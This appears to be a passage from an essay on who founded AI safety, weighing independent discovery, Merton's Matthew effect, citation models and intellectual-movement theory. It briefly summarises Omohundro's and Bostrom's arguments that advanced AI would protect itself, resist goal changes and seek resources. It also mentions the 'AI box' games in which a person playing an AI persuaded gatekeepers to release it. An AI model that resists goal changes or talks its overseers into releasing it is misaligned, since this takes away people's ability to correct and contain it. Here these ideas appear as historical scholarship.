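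Wiener is a better candidate for independent discovery. He knew Turing's work on computing, so he wasn't isolated, but his 1960 warning rests on a different argument. Turing argued that machines would take control because they would outstrip us, while Wiener argued that a machine could do harm without great intelligence, simply because it had the wrong purpose. The two made the same discovery less than ten years apart if what counts is the conclusion, but different discoveries if what counts is the reason for it.

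In 1984, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a reason much like Wiener's. He said that people who leave a machine to choose its own means may find too late that it has misinterpreted their goals, and he compared them to the characters in *Faust*, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". Minsky worked at MIT, where Wiener had taught for decades, so he seems more likely to have inherited the idea than rediscovered it. But two writers who grew up with the same tales about careless wishes could also apply them to computers without having read each other. Their ideas still wouldn't be fully independent, because they would have a common source.

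### Self-improvement that runs away

In 1959, six years before his better-known version, Good first argued that machines designing better machines would set off an "explosion". But John W. Campbell had described much the same process in a 1935 science fiction story, "The Machine". In the story, the people of another planet ask a thinking machine to make a better thinking machine. It starts slowly, and "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly". It is unclear whether Good knew the story. If he didn't, he rediscovered the idea 24 years later.

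The link from Good to Vinge is firmer, because Vinge quoted Good's argument in his 1993 essay on the singularity. But Vinge may have reached part of the argument on his own. In his earlier book *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled attempting "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". That sounds as if he ran into the problem while working rather than by reading about it, though he may have taken his explanation of it from Good.

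The evidence about Yudkowsky is unusually good because he described how he first met the idea. He read Vinge's passage about the abyss as a teenager, thought "Yep. He's right", and knew how he would spend his life. In 1998 Robin Hanson invited him and more than thirty other people to comment on Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky thought that another commenter, Max More, underestimated how different from people an AI would be, and the disagreement prompted him to start "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first long work on the subject. *Creating Friendly AI* did not cite Good, but Yudkowsky had learned the core of Good's argument through Vinge, which shows that a missing citation is weak evidence of independence.

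Wei Dai, the computer engineer on Ngo's list of founders, also got the worry from Vinge. As a college freshman in 1994, he read *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge's 1992 novel about a self-improving AI that threatens everyone's existence. Bostrom joined the extropians mailing list the following year and learned about AI there, among people who were already discussing Vinge. By 1997 he was asking in print whether anyone could program a superintelligence in advance to be good. Yudkowsky, Dai and Bostrom noticed the same danger within a few years of each other, but they are closer to one independent discovery than to three, because Yudkowsky and Dai had read Vinge and Bostrom had joined a discussion that Vinge helped to start.

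Yudkowsky didn't inherit all of his views from Vinge. According to Dai, he at first wanted to bring the singularity on as fast as possible and turned to safety only around 2000. Vinge's warnings had been available to him, so he took the mechanism from Vinge years before he took the danger seriously. A later idea shows how hard the tests are to apply inside a small community. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed "selective support", favouring some technologies over others so that the safer ones arrive first. Bostrom published a similar proposal in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". The two proposals pass the tests of equivalence and closeness in time, but both men belonged to the same circle, and nobody could now establish that they reached the idea independently.

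Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and critic of AI outside that circle, is the best candidate for an independent discoverer of runaway improvement. He wrote in 1987 that if artificial intelligences were possible at all, the first successes could lead swiftly to superintelligent ones. Good's argument had been in print for more than twenty years by then, so Schwartz could have come across it. A historian would need his letters or his library to find out whether he had.

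### The problem of hindsight

A sceptic could object that searching for precursors is unfair to the people who came later. Once we know a mature idea, we recognise it in any old text that vaguely suggests it, and we supply the missing parts ourselves. Sociologists of science call this habit adumbrationism. Taken far enough, it would leave no idea with a discoverer, because someone earlier has always said something similar.

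The objection is right about some cases. Historians can address it by deciding what the idea consists of before they read the old books. For runaway self-improvement, a reasonable list has three parts. A machine designs a better machine, the better machine repeats the process so that the gains build on one another, and the resulting machines far surpass people. Historians then give a book credit only for the parts it states.

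Butler fails this stricter test because he thought people were improving the machines, and he described no machine that designs its successor. Ray Solomonoff, the mathematician who founded algorithmic information theory, speculated in 1985 that there could be ten thousand copies of the first human-level AI ten years after it was built. That would be a very large increase in computing power, but copying a machine isn't designing a better one. Campbell passes the first two parts, but he wrote a story and didn't argue that it would happen. Good passes all three and argues that it would. The stricter test makes the long list of precursors much shorter, but Good stays on it, and he published before Yudkowsky was born.

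The same standard gives Yudkowsky and Bostrom credit where they were more specific than their predecessors. A historian who credits Wiener with the whole problem of giving machines the right values is reading later ideas into his work. Good's 1982 proposal is a harder case. He suggested giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, together with discussions of ethics, and letting it form general theories from them. Researchers later took up the idea that machines might learn values from human examples. If they hadn't read Good, that would be a fairly detailed rediscovery.

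### From an available idea to a field

Neither idea is as clear a case of multiple independent discovery as calculus. Wiener plausibly arrived on his own at the worry that machines could escape control, and Campbell and perhaps Schwartz plausibly did the same for runaway improvement, but many more people took these ideas from earlier writers. Still, someone could have worried about either problem in 1965 without help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so it is hard to credit them with discovering these two ideas in their broad form.

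Even if several people discovered the founding ideas independently, it doesn't follow that the field would have formed without its founders. Merton thought a discovery was inevitable only if enough people were working on the problem, a condition his followers often omit. He wrote that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many people were trying, so we can't say how many are needed to make a solution likely. He also argued that a discovery doesn't become part of science just by being made. Many published ideas go unnoticed until someone rediscovers them, so he thought it useful for several people to put forward the same idea, which gives it a better chance of being noticed. Someone who repeats a neglected idea until others act on it has therefore made a contribution, even without discovering the idea.

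Dai's story suggests how an idea can be available without a field forming around it. He was worried about an AI takeover in 1994, six years before the Singularity Institute existed, but he assumed plenty of smarter people would work on the problem and went into cryptography. If many people reason as Dai did, wide knowledge of a danger could reduce the number who work on it. Vinge was a computer science professor with a large readership, but as far as Dai knows, he stayed off the early mailing lists and had no contact with anyone in AI safety.

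There is little evidence that people independently set up organisations to work on AI safety. There were at least two public alarms in 2000. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make people an endangered species, and he reached far more readers than Yudkowsky did. But Joy wanted researchers to give up the dangerous technologies, and he didn't start an institute to make them safe. The nearest thing to a second founding is Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, but it wasn't independent, because Bostrom had become an adviser to the Singularity Institute while he was still at Yale.

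## Testing for the Matthew effect

Good, Vinge and others stated the broad worries about AI before Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, so priority can't explain why these two get more credit in histories. Another possible explanation is Merton's Matthew effect, in which famous people get more credit than others for comparable work. If the effect applied in AI safety, Yudkowsky and Bostrom must have had some standing before they got the credit, and less prominent people who did similar work must have got less of it.

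### What Nobel laureates told Zuckerman

In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates about their careers. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton used her interviews to describe how fame affects credit. One physicist told her that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which promises more to those who already have. He thought the laureates were good witnesses because they benefited from the unfairness they described.

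The laureates described this happening in collaborations and in independent multiples, where several scientists reach the same idea separately. A chemist said that people who saw a laureate's name on a collaborative paper tended to forget the other names. Some laureates tried to correct this by listing junior colleagues first, but one admitted that readers still gave the famous author the credit. As an example of an independent multiple, a laureate recalled a scientist who proposed an experiment but could find nobody to run it. Others had the same idea, ran the experiment and won the Nobel Prize. "As it is, he's a footnote," the laureate said. Another physicist said that when he was unknown, famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out, and once he was famous he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

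Merton relied on these settings because everyone involved has done roughly the same work, so a difference in credit can't easily come from a difference in quality. His own paper turned out to be an example. In 1973 he conceded that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that she should have been listed as a co-author. He was one of the best-known sociologists in America, and she had finished her doctorate in 1965.

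Recognition can be unequal even without favouritism. The French Academy has forty seats, so it has always had to leave out writers as good as its members. Merton called their place "the 41st chair", and its occupants included Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust. Any honour with a fixed number of places can turn a tiny difference in merit into a large difference in recognition. Short histories have a similar limit. If a writer has room for only two founders of AI safety, the third candidate gets no credit, even if their claim is almost as strong.

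Merton also thought that misallocated credit could be useful. Scientists can't read everything. One study he cited found that an individual chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and another found that psychologists chose 15% to 23% of their reading by the author's name. So an idea is more likely to get noticed if it has a famous name on it. Merton tentatively suggested that one announcement by an eminent scientist might do as much for an idea as several independent announcements by unknown ones. He gave the example of Freud. Other people had hit on many of Freud's ideas, but only Freud got psychologists to pay attention to them.

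The drawback is that good work by unknown people can go unread. A British Association committee once rejected a paper that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it.

### Cumulative advantage

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton put more weight on the resources that recognition brings, such as posts, equipment, able students and grants. These help a scientist do better work and so earn more recognition, a process Merton called cumulative advantage. The Matthew effect gives two people different credit for the same work, whereas cumulative advantage leads to differences in the work itself. Yudkowsky did more for AI safety than other early writers, but a sociologist could argue that he was able to do so partly because he had an institute behind him from the age of twenty.

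Merton also asked why the gaps don't grow forever. Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller together had about a third of the American laureates, and the rest were elsewhere. He guessed that ambitious young scientists leave to escape their teachers' shadow, that poorer universities concentrate their money on a few departments, and that governments deliberately spread funds. The data he cited were mixed. A 1982 study of chemists and biochemists found that inequality in publications grew as a group aged, but inequality in citations did not.

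### A model with two authors

A simple urn model can show how much inequality early luck could produce by itself. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The colours stand for two authors whose work is equally good, and the balls stand for their citations. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) describes cumulative advantage in citing similarly, with the chance that a writer picks a paper proportional to the citations it already has.

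If author A has *a* of the *n* citations so far, A gets the next one with probability *a/n*. Starting from one each, A gets both of the next two citations with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The same is true of B, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that they get one each. Simkin and Roychowdhury show in *Re-inventing Willis* that every possible split remains equally likely however many citations are added. When the two authors have 100 citations between them, A has any number from 1 to 99 with equal probability. In 20 of those 99 cases, one of the two has at least 90, so two equally good authors end up at least as unequal as 90 to 10 about one time in five.

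Now suppose that A starts with two citations and B with one. A's expected share after the next citation is:

(a + a/n) / (n + 1) = a/n

This is the share A had before, so A's expected share stays at two-thirds however long the process runs. The actual share can still change a lot, especially at the start.

| Starting citations, A and B | A's expected share | Chance that A ends below half | Chance that A ends with 90% or more |
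|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 25% | 19% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Simple reinforcement preserves the leader's expected share of citations but does not increase it. Merton described a stronger effect in 1968, in which the rich get richer fast enough to make the poor relatively poorer. That requires the leader to attract more than a proportional share of new citations. If A had two citations and B had one, and writers chose between them in proportion to the square of existing citations, A would have a four in five chance of getting the next one, and A's expected share would rise from 67% to 70%. Readers who remember only the most famous name would behave somewhat like this, and so would donors who funded only the best-known institute.

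The bottom row of the table shows that luck matters much less once both authors have plenty of citations. Around 2000 hardly anyone was writing at length about the dangers of advanced AI, so the field resembled the top rows, where a few chance mentions could decide who became the standard reference. But we can't use the model to show that this happened, because a split of 90 to 10 could come from either luck or better work. Collecting more histories won't separate these explanations if the historians copied from one another.

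### How large is the effect?

Citations reflect quality, visibility and reputation, as *Top performers and top journals* (2026) points out. To isolate reputation, researchers need a case where an author's standing changes but the work stays the same. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) used appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research foundation that selects leading American life scientists. An appointment brings money as well as prestige, so a winner's later papers might really be better. Azoulay and colleagues therefore concentrated on papers the winners had published before they were appointed.

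They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not this appointment. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had been cited at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. If the appointee's paper was then cited more than its match, the appointee's new standing was the most likely reason.

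Azoulay and colleagues found that the winners' papers gained, on average, only slightly more citations than the control papers, an effect they call "small and limited to a short window of time". MIT News reported an overall gain of 12%, but in the researchers' 2012 working paper that figure is for papers written after the appointment, and it comes from a looser comparison that did not match papers by journal. Matching by journal removed more than a third of the gain. Among papers written before the appointment, the gain was clearest for those from the year just before it. They received 24 more citations over ten years than the control papers, which averaged 68.

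Reputation mattered more when readers had less information about a paper's quality. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated in papers that covered newer topics or drew on distant fields. Winners who were less eminent beforehand also gained more.

Early AI safety had most of these features. It was new, it mixed philosophy with computer science, it appeared mostly outside journals, and no experiment could yet settle its main claims. The Matthew effect could therefore have been stronger there than in the life sciences. But everyone in the sample already had a successful career, so the results are weak evidence about someone who starts with no reputation.

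Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested for the Matthew effect in independent multiples. They found 1,611 races in which separate teams of structural biologists had worked out the shape of the same protein before either could see the other's result. The team that published second received 21% fewer citations, or about 44% of the pair's total. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a much larger penalty, with an average guess equivalent to 29% of the total.

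Hill and Stein then divided the labs into better-known and lesser-known halves, based on how many citations each lab's record predicted.

| Race | Share of citations for the team that published first |
|---|---|
| Labs of similar reputation | 55% |
| Better-known lab beats lesser-known lab | 65% |
| Lesser-known lab beats better-known lab | 46% |

Publishing first raised a lab's share of the citations about 5 percentage points above an even split, and a better reputation added another 9 or 10. A lesser-known lab could publish first and still get less than half the citations. Hill and Stein found little difference in quality between the competing protein models, so better work probably doesn't explain the gap in citations.

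This is good evidence that the Matthew effect exists, but the effect is too small to explain the pattern in AI safety by itself. Even a lesser-known lab that lost its race kept 35% of the citations, so the winner got less than twice as many. In the illustrative count of founding credit from five accounts, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each had 23 times the share of anyone else. Favouritism on the scale that Hill and Stein measured would have to compound many times to produce that ratio. More plausibly, several things contributed, including the small number of people a short history can name and real differences in what people did.

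### Omohundro and Bostrom on instrumental goals

The most promising test within AI safety involves two authors who wrote about the same idea. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. A machine with a harmless goal could therefore do a great deal of harm. Omohundro had taught computer science at the University of Illinois, so he was not an outsider. When he presented the argument at a conference on artificial general intelligence, he said that comments from several people, particularly Carl Shulman, had led him to add to the paper.

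Four years later, Bostrom (2012) paired his orthogonality thesis with the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will*. Under the second thesis, intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any purpose. He gave both theses a chapter in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom inherited the idea of instrumental convergence from Omohundro and acknowledged this in a note to the 2012 paper, where he calls Omohundro's two papers on the subject "pioneering".

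Whether this is a Matthew effect depends on how much Bostrom added. His intermediate goals largely match Omohundro's drives. But Omohundro described how self-improving AI systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, while Bostrom made a more general claim about what agents have reason to do. He also combined this claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A reader of Omohundro could still hope that a very intelligent machine would choose good goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, that hope has little support, and convergence then explains why even a trivial goal could be dangerous. Bostrom therefore earned some of his credit with new work, and only the rest could be due to his reputation.

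Total citations can't show how large that part is, because people cite *Superintelligence* for many reasons. A case in Merton's 1988 paper suggests a better comparison. In 1966 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby published two joint papers back to back, the first on a method and the second on its results. Hubby was senior author of the first, and Lewontin, who was better known among the readers, was senior author of the second. The second paper got about 525 citations, compared with 310 for the first. Nearly everyone who cited the first paper also cited the second, but many people cited only the second.

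A historian could look for the same asymmetry in papers about instrumental goals by counting how many each year cite Omohundro alone, Bostrom alone, or both. Bostrom's first paper on convergence came out in 2012. If citations of Omohundro alone nearly stopped after *Superintelligence* made Bostrom famous in 2014, then Bostrom probably displaced Omohundro. If joint citations rose instead, Bostrom's fame brought Omohundro new readers, which would support Merton's point about visibility.

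Three reference pages hint at the outcome. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* and EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* both use Omohundro's term. The first lists three of his works, and the second cites him along with a 2010 paper by Shulman. A 2014 explainer from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) uses the term "instrumental convergence" and takes its definition from Bostrom. Perhaps whoever renames an idea gets much of the credit from readers who learn it under the new name. Three pages are far too few to establish that, but the citation count could test it.

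### A founder without credentials

The Matthew effect explains Yudkowsky's case less well. In 2000 he was twenty, with no degree and no academic post, and Merton's theory predicts that such a person will lose credit. Merton's 1988 paper describes S. K. Roy, who did important experiments on rice as a student of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit. But Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected people to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it."

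The people with academic standing did not become the founders. *AI risk bibliography draft*, a reading list on LessWrong, includes works by Good from 1965, 1970 and 1982, Minsky's comments from 1984, and a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Minsky was among the most famous AI researchers in the world. If fame were enough, histories would name him as a founder of AI safety, and some of the credit might since have moved to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneers who spoke out in 2023. A defender of Merton could fairly answer that the effect applies only to comparable work, and that a few pages by Minsky don't compare with a career. But then Yudkowsky's work, not his reputation, set him apart at first.

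A better reply is that academic standing was the wrong kind of status to consider. Azoulay and colleagues note in their working paper that even groups of strangers form a status hierarchy almost immediately, and that people gain status by associating with those who already have it. Mailing lists have high-status members too. Yudkowsky may have had little status at universities but been a leading figure among the extropians, and the Matthew effect could have worked for him there.

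The reply has a timing problem. Standing can only explain credit that came after it, and Yudkowsky got his standing on the lists largely by writing about AI. That standing could have helped him keep a lead, but it doesn't explain how he got one.

It also seems to predict that insiders would concentrate credit more than outsiders do, since they felt his status most. The little evidence available points the other way. Ngo, an insider, named eleven founders, while Torres, a hostile critic, named two. Muehlhauser, another insider, gave Yudkowsky extra space but apologised for it and mentioned many other people. An outsider who can't judge who did what has to rely on familiar names, much as readers of unfamiliar kinds of research did in the study by Azoulay and colleagues. Credit may therefore have become more concentrated as people who weren't there retold the story.

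The Singularity Institute's collaborative founding fits this suggestion. Muehlhauser named Yudkowsky's co-founders in 2012, while Burden and colleagues and TIME left them out in 2023, when Yudkowsky was the only famous founder. But Yudkowsky probably also contributed more, since he did the institute's early research and stayed on as its best-known figure, so the omission isn't purely favouritism.

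Yudkowsky's "selective support" and Bostrom's "differential technological development" are similar proposals and may be an independent multiple, the other setting in which Merton described the Matthew effect. People in the field still use Bostrom's term. Bostrom had a doctorate and an academic post, and he published in a journal, where an article is easier to cite than an essay on a website. If the Matthew effect influenced the outcome, it shifted credit from Yudkowsky to Bostrom. So, at least among academics, the effect explains Bostrom's share of the credit more naturally than Yudkowsky's.

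### Lost and misplaced names

People can also lose credit because their ideas succeed. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", where an idea becomes so widely known that people stop mentioning its source. Someone can write about an "intelligence explosion" without naming Good, and few people who say "AI safety" think of Yampolskiy. Merton believed that many of these omissions did no harm, because knowledgeable colleagues would recognise the source anyway. His argument is weaker in AI safety, where most people arrived recently and never knew the source.

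Obliteration works against the Matthew effect, since the most successful ideas are the most likely to be used without credit. If it is happening to the founders, technical papers should mention Yudkowsky and Bostrom less and less, even when using their ideas. Researchers could check this in the conference papers that Silva and Oduro collected. Merton also noticed that people may credit a later work instead of the source it builds on. This could happen to Omohundro, whose argument many readers will have encountered in *Superintelligence*.

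Stigler's law, by contrast, is that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed it in 1980 and named Merton as its discoverer so that the law would apply to itself. Mathematicians call the model with the coloured balls, for example, the Pólya urn, after George Pólya, who described it with Florian Eggenberger in 1923, but Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that Andrei Markov had used it in 1907. They describe a similar history for cumulative advantage in citations. Derek de Solla Price gave it that name in 1976, using a model that Herbert Simon had already published. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert rediscovered the model, which then became known as "preferential attachment".

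The two processes have opposite effects on the concentration of credit. Obliteration leaves an idea with no name attached, so nobody gets credit for it. Under Stigler's law, one person gets all the credit, including the share that belonged to earlier people. Either can happen to an idea like instrumental convergence, because people can use it without mentioning Omohundro or Bostrom. Founding credit is less likely to disappear, because anyone who asks who founded a field expects a name.

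## Weighing individual founders against the networks around them

Yudkowsky had no reputation when he started, so his early credit must have come from what he did, the people around him, or both. Historians argued over how to divide credit between individuals and their surroundings long before anyone worried about AI.

### Great men and the spirit of the times

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle gave the classic statement of great-man history in 1840. In *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, he declared that history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". His heroes included Muhammad, Shakespeare, Luther and Napoleon. He answered the objection that the times produce the man by arguing that some ages had needed a great man and not found one. A follower of Carlyle could make the same argument about AI safety, because Good proposed an association in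 1970 and hardly anyone took up the work for thirty years.

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the Victorian statistician Francis Galton tried to measure genius by counting the eminent relatives of eminent men. He concluded that great ability was inherited and would usually overcome obstacles. But in *English Men of Science* (1874) he listed simultaneous discoveries, such as the prediction of Neptune by Le Verrier and Adams, and inferred that few discoveries belong wholly to one person. He wrote that vague ideas "float in conversation and literature" until somebody quicker than the rest sees them clearly.

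The main rival to great-man history attributes change to the *Zeitgeist*, or spirit of the times. New World Encyclopedia's *Edwin G. Boring* credits the Harvard psychologist with bringing the concept to his profession. Boring's *Fechner* (1961) describes the Zeitgeist as the slant that scientists unconsciously take from the opinion of their day. Its subject, Gustav Fechner, became known as the founder of psychophysics because he worked out how to measure sensations, but Boring pointed out that he never tried to found it. Fechner was more interested in defending a philosophy in which mind pervades nature, and later psychologists kept his methods and ignored most of the philosophy.

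Fechner's successors made him a founder. Wiener and Good could become founders of AI safety in the same way, if enough people in the field decided that their own work began with Wiener's and Good's. Yudkowsky is different because he set out to start a field.

Both theories are too easy to apply after the event. If an idea spread, people can always say the times were ripe for it, and if one person spread it, they can say that person was great. Merton thought the two theories conflicted only when people pushed them to "indefensible extremes". He accepted that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called the genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. Someone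 else could have replaced Kelvin in any one of these, but it took 30 other scientists to make them all.

Merton's definition suggests measuring founders by counting the people who could stand in for them. For the ideas discussed so far, Bostrom could stand in for much of Yudkowsky's work, and Yudkowsky and Omohundro for much of Bostrom's. Both lists are shorter than Kelvin's, though nobody has studied either man's work as thoroughly as Merton studied Kelvin's.

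But the definition covers only discoveries. Kelvin's 30 stand-ins never had to meet, because physics already had journals, professors and students to receive their results. Stand-ins for the founder of a new field would also have to find one another, and someone would have to persuade others to join.

### How groups form

In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane examined research areas in rural sociology and mathematics. In each she found a small core of productive researchers who kept in touch across universities and linked many less active people who would otherwise have had little contact. She called such a core an invisible college. It has no building or membership list, so outsiders tend to see its members as separate individuals.

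Early AI safety had something like an invisible college. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson met on the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s and kept taking part in one another's projects. Hanson organised the 1998 discussion that prompted Yudkowsky to write at length about AI, Bostrom advised the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom's Oxford institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. A historian who credits one of the three with an idea from those years is usually guessing about what the other two contributed.

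Nicholas Mullins, another American sociologist, described how such groups grow in his 1973 account of theory groups in sociology. They start as scattered people with no particular connection, become a network when those people begin to write to one another, and become a cluster when enough of them gather in one or two places and start training newcomers. In the last stage the group becomes an ordinary specialty, with jobs and journals, and its members drift apart. AI safety fits this sequence fairly well. Good and Vinge belong to the scattered stage, and the mailing lists formed the network. The clusters were in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the specialty took shape after about 2015.

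Mullins also noticed that a successful group needs an intellectual leader, who sets out its ideas, and an organisational leader, who finds jobs, money and meeting places. The two leaders can be different people. Yudkowsky was the Singularity Institute's intellectual leader, but Tyler Emerson became its executive director in 2004, and Michael Vassar and then Muehlhauser later ran it. Short histories of the field almost never mention Emerson.

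One reason few names survive, according to Randall Collins, is that only about three to six rival schools can hold attention at one time. He proposed this "law of small numbers" in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), a study of philosophers in Europe and Asia over more than two thousand years. Thinkers need opponents to argue with, so there is rarely just one school, but an audience can't follow a dozen. Anyone who arrives late has to join an existing school or go unnoticed.

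Around 2002, a reader interested in superhuman AI could have found roughly four positions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to turn out well, Bill Joy wanted to give up the research, Yudkowsky wanted to make the machines friendly, and many AI researchers thought the subject premature. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. He wanted machines to value human happiness, which to most readers would have sounded much like Yudkowsky's position. Collins's law would explain, without assuming that his book was worse, why Hibbard got so little credit. The explanation is loose, though, because a historian can nearly always divide opinion into three to six schools.

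### Four conditions for a movement

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offer a more specific set of claims. They treat new schools of thought as relatives of social movements. In their definition, people form a scientific or intellectual movement when they organise to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. Four conditions make such a movement more likely to appear or succeed:

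- High-status intellectuals have complaints about the main ideas of the day.
- Participants can get resources, such as jobs, money, prestige and places to publish.
- Members have places where they can spend time with possible recruits.
- Members present their ideas in ways that appeal to people already in the field.

AI safety met these conditions at very different times between 1996 and 2015.

AI safety did badly on the first condition until nearly the end of that period. In 1996, Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity", which made his name on the Extropian list. Bostrom was still a student, and Hanson didn't become an assistant professor until 1999. Joy and Vinge had status and complaints, but neither led a movement for safe AI. Timelines Wiki dates the change to 2014, when Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke about the danger of AI. Frickel and Gross expect senior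 people to lead because they have the freedom and resources to take risks, so a movement led by a teenager and a graduate student looks like a counterexample.

They could reply that a movement, as they define it, has to meet resistance from other scholars, and in 2000 most AI researchers hadn't heard of Yudkowsky and so had nothing to resist. Perhaps the movement in their sense began around 2014, when worry about advanced AI reached computer science departments with support from famous people. In that case the theory fits the field's growth quite well but explains little about how a small group kept the subject alive for the fifteen years before.

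Resources came slowly. For several years the Singularity Institute did little except support Yudkowsky's research. In 2005 the Oxford institute added university posts and a respected name. It also helped with publication. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which included two chapters by Yudkowsky, who had no degree. Frickel and Gross think that movements eventually need secure academic jobs, but the Singularity Institute managed without them at first because private donors paid its staff.

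The field met the third condition especially well. The SL4 mailing list followed the Extropian list. Yudkowsky started it around 2000 for people who already took superhuman AI seriously. Some members took part in his "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Timelines Wiki records two games in 2002 and one in 2005, all of which the AI won. The gatekeeper in 2005 was Carl Shulman, who later became a researcher in the field. The Singularity Institute held public conferences every year from 2006 and later brought in groups of visiting researchers for one to three months at a time. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays there reached people who had never joined a mailing list.

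On the fourth condition, the early writers appealed to the wrong audience. Talk of the singularity attracted Extropians and put off many academics. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote "supergoals" where others would have written "final goals", and never used the standard term "utility function". Bostrom saw the problem early, and in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give such ideas a more academically respectable form. The Singularity Institute gave up the "Singularity" brand and became MIRI in 2013, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year.

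Presenting ideas well includes telling a good story about where they came from. Frickel and Gross think a movement needs an account of its origins and most important figures because this helps make it legitimate, according to *R5* (2023), a detailed set of reading notes on the theory. Members therefore have a reason to write founder-centred accounts, even if the accounts are inaccurate. It is also easier for a new recruit to remember that two people saw the danger early than to remember who was on SL4.

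Some people in AI safety knew this theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for MIRI's website, Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014) that it was "largely mistaken" to think the best new ideas drive science. He said ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. Muehlhauser didn't say whether he meant to use the advice, but he was clearly interested in how movements succeed.

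The theory has weaknesses as an explanation. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a few generalisations about what helps or hinders movements, with little explanation of how each condition works in a particular case. Frickel and Gross also don't say how much of each condition is enough, so almost any successful movement can be made to fit. Frickel told Muehlhauser he wanted more comparisons, because a single case study can't reveal much about general patterns.

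Machine ethics, a neighbouring field whose researchers study how to build machines that behave morally, would make a useful comparison. They held a symposium at a major AI association in 2005, and Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in 2008. Machine ethics therefore had professors and publishers well before AI safety had many of either. But it had no equivalent of SL4 or Overcoming Bias, where thousands of strangers could read about the subject every day and join in. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that places to recruit mattered more than early academic status.

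Even if networks made the field, Yudkowsky and Bostrom built a good part of those networks, so this conclusion takes less credit from them than it might seem to. Yudkowsky started SL4 and LessWrong and wrote much of what drew people to Overcoming Bias. Bostrom did much of the work on academic positions and respectable presentation.

### Why did young outsiders do it?

In an online exchange with Ngo, Dai wondered why nobody with credentials and connections founded the field after Vinge's 1993 essay, leaving the task to "a bunch of kids/students". Ngo wasn't surprised. He thought young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older people's thinking is more shaped by existing ideas and they have more to lose.

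The first of Ngo's reasons doesn't fit the record very well. Wiener was in his sixties when he warned about machines given the wrong purpose, Good was 48 when he published his best-known argument, and Vinge was a professor. Their training didn't stop them from seeing the danger. Ngo's reason may still hold in a weaker form, in which their training kept them from seeing the danger as a problem someone could work on every day, as Yudkowsky did.

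Fear of losing something is a better explanation, though it depends on what people had to lose. Writing about the danger carried little professional risk. Richard Posner, a federal judge and one of America's best-known legal scholars, discussed it at some length in a 2004 book and remained a judge. Giving up an established career to work on it would have been a much greater sacrifice. A twenty-year-old with no job had much less to give up. If this was the obstacle, established researchers should have joined once the subject could support a normal academic career, and several did. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in 2016, after *Superintelligence* had been published and large donors had arrived.

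Dai doubted that young outsiders usually start new fields. He said that much more established researchers had founded cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory. He allowed that these fields were narrow and mathematical when they began, which may make them poor comparisons. Founders can also be young without being outsiders. Turing was 24 when he published his famous paper on computation, but he was a fellow of a Cambridge college. Yudkowsky was both young and an outsider, which is rarer.

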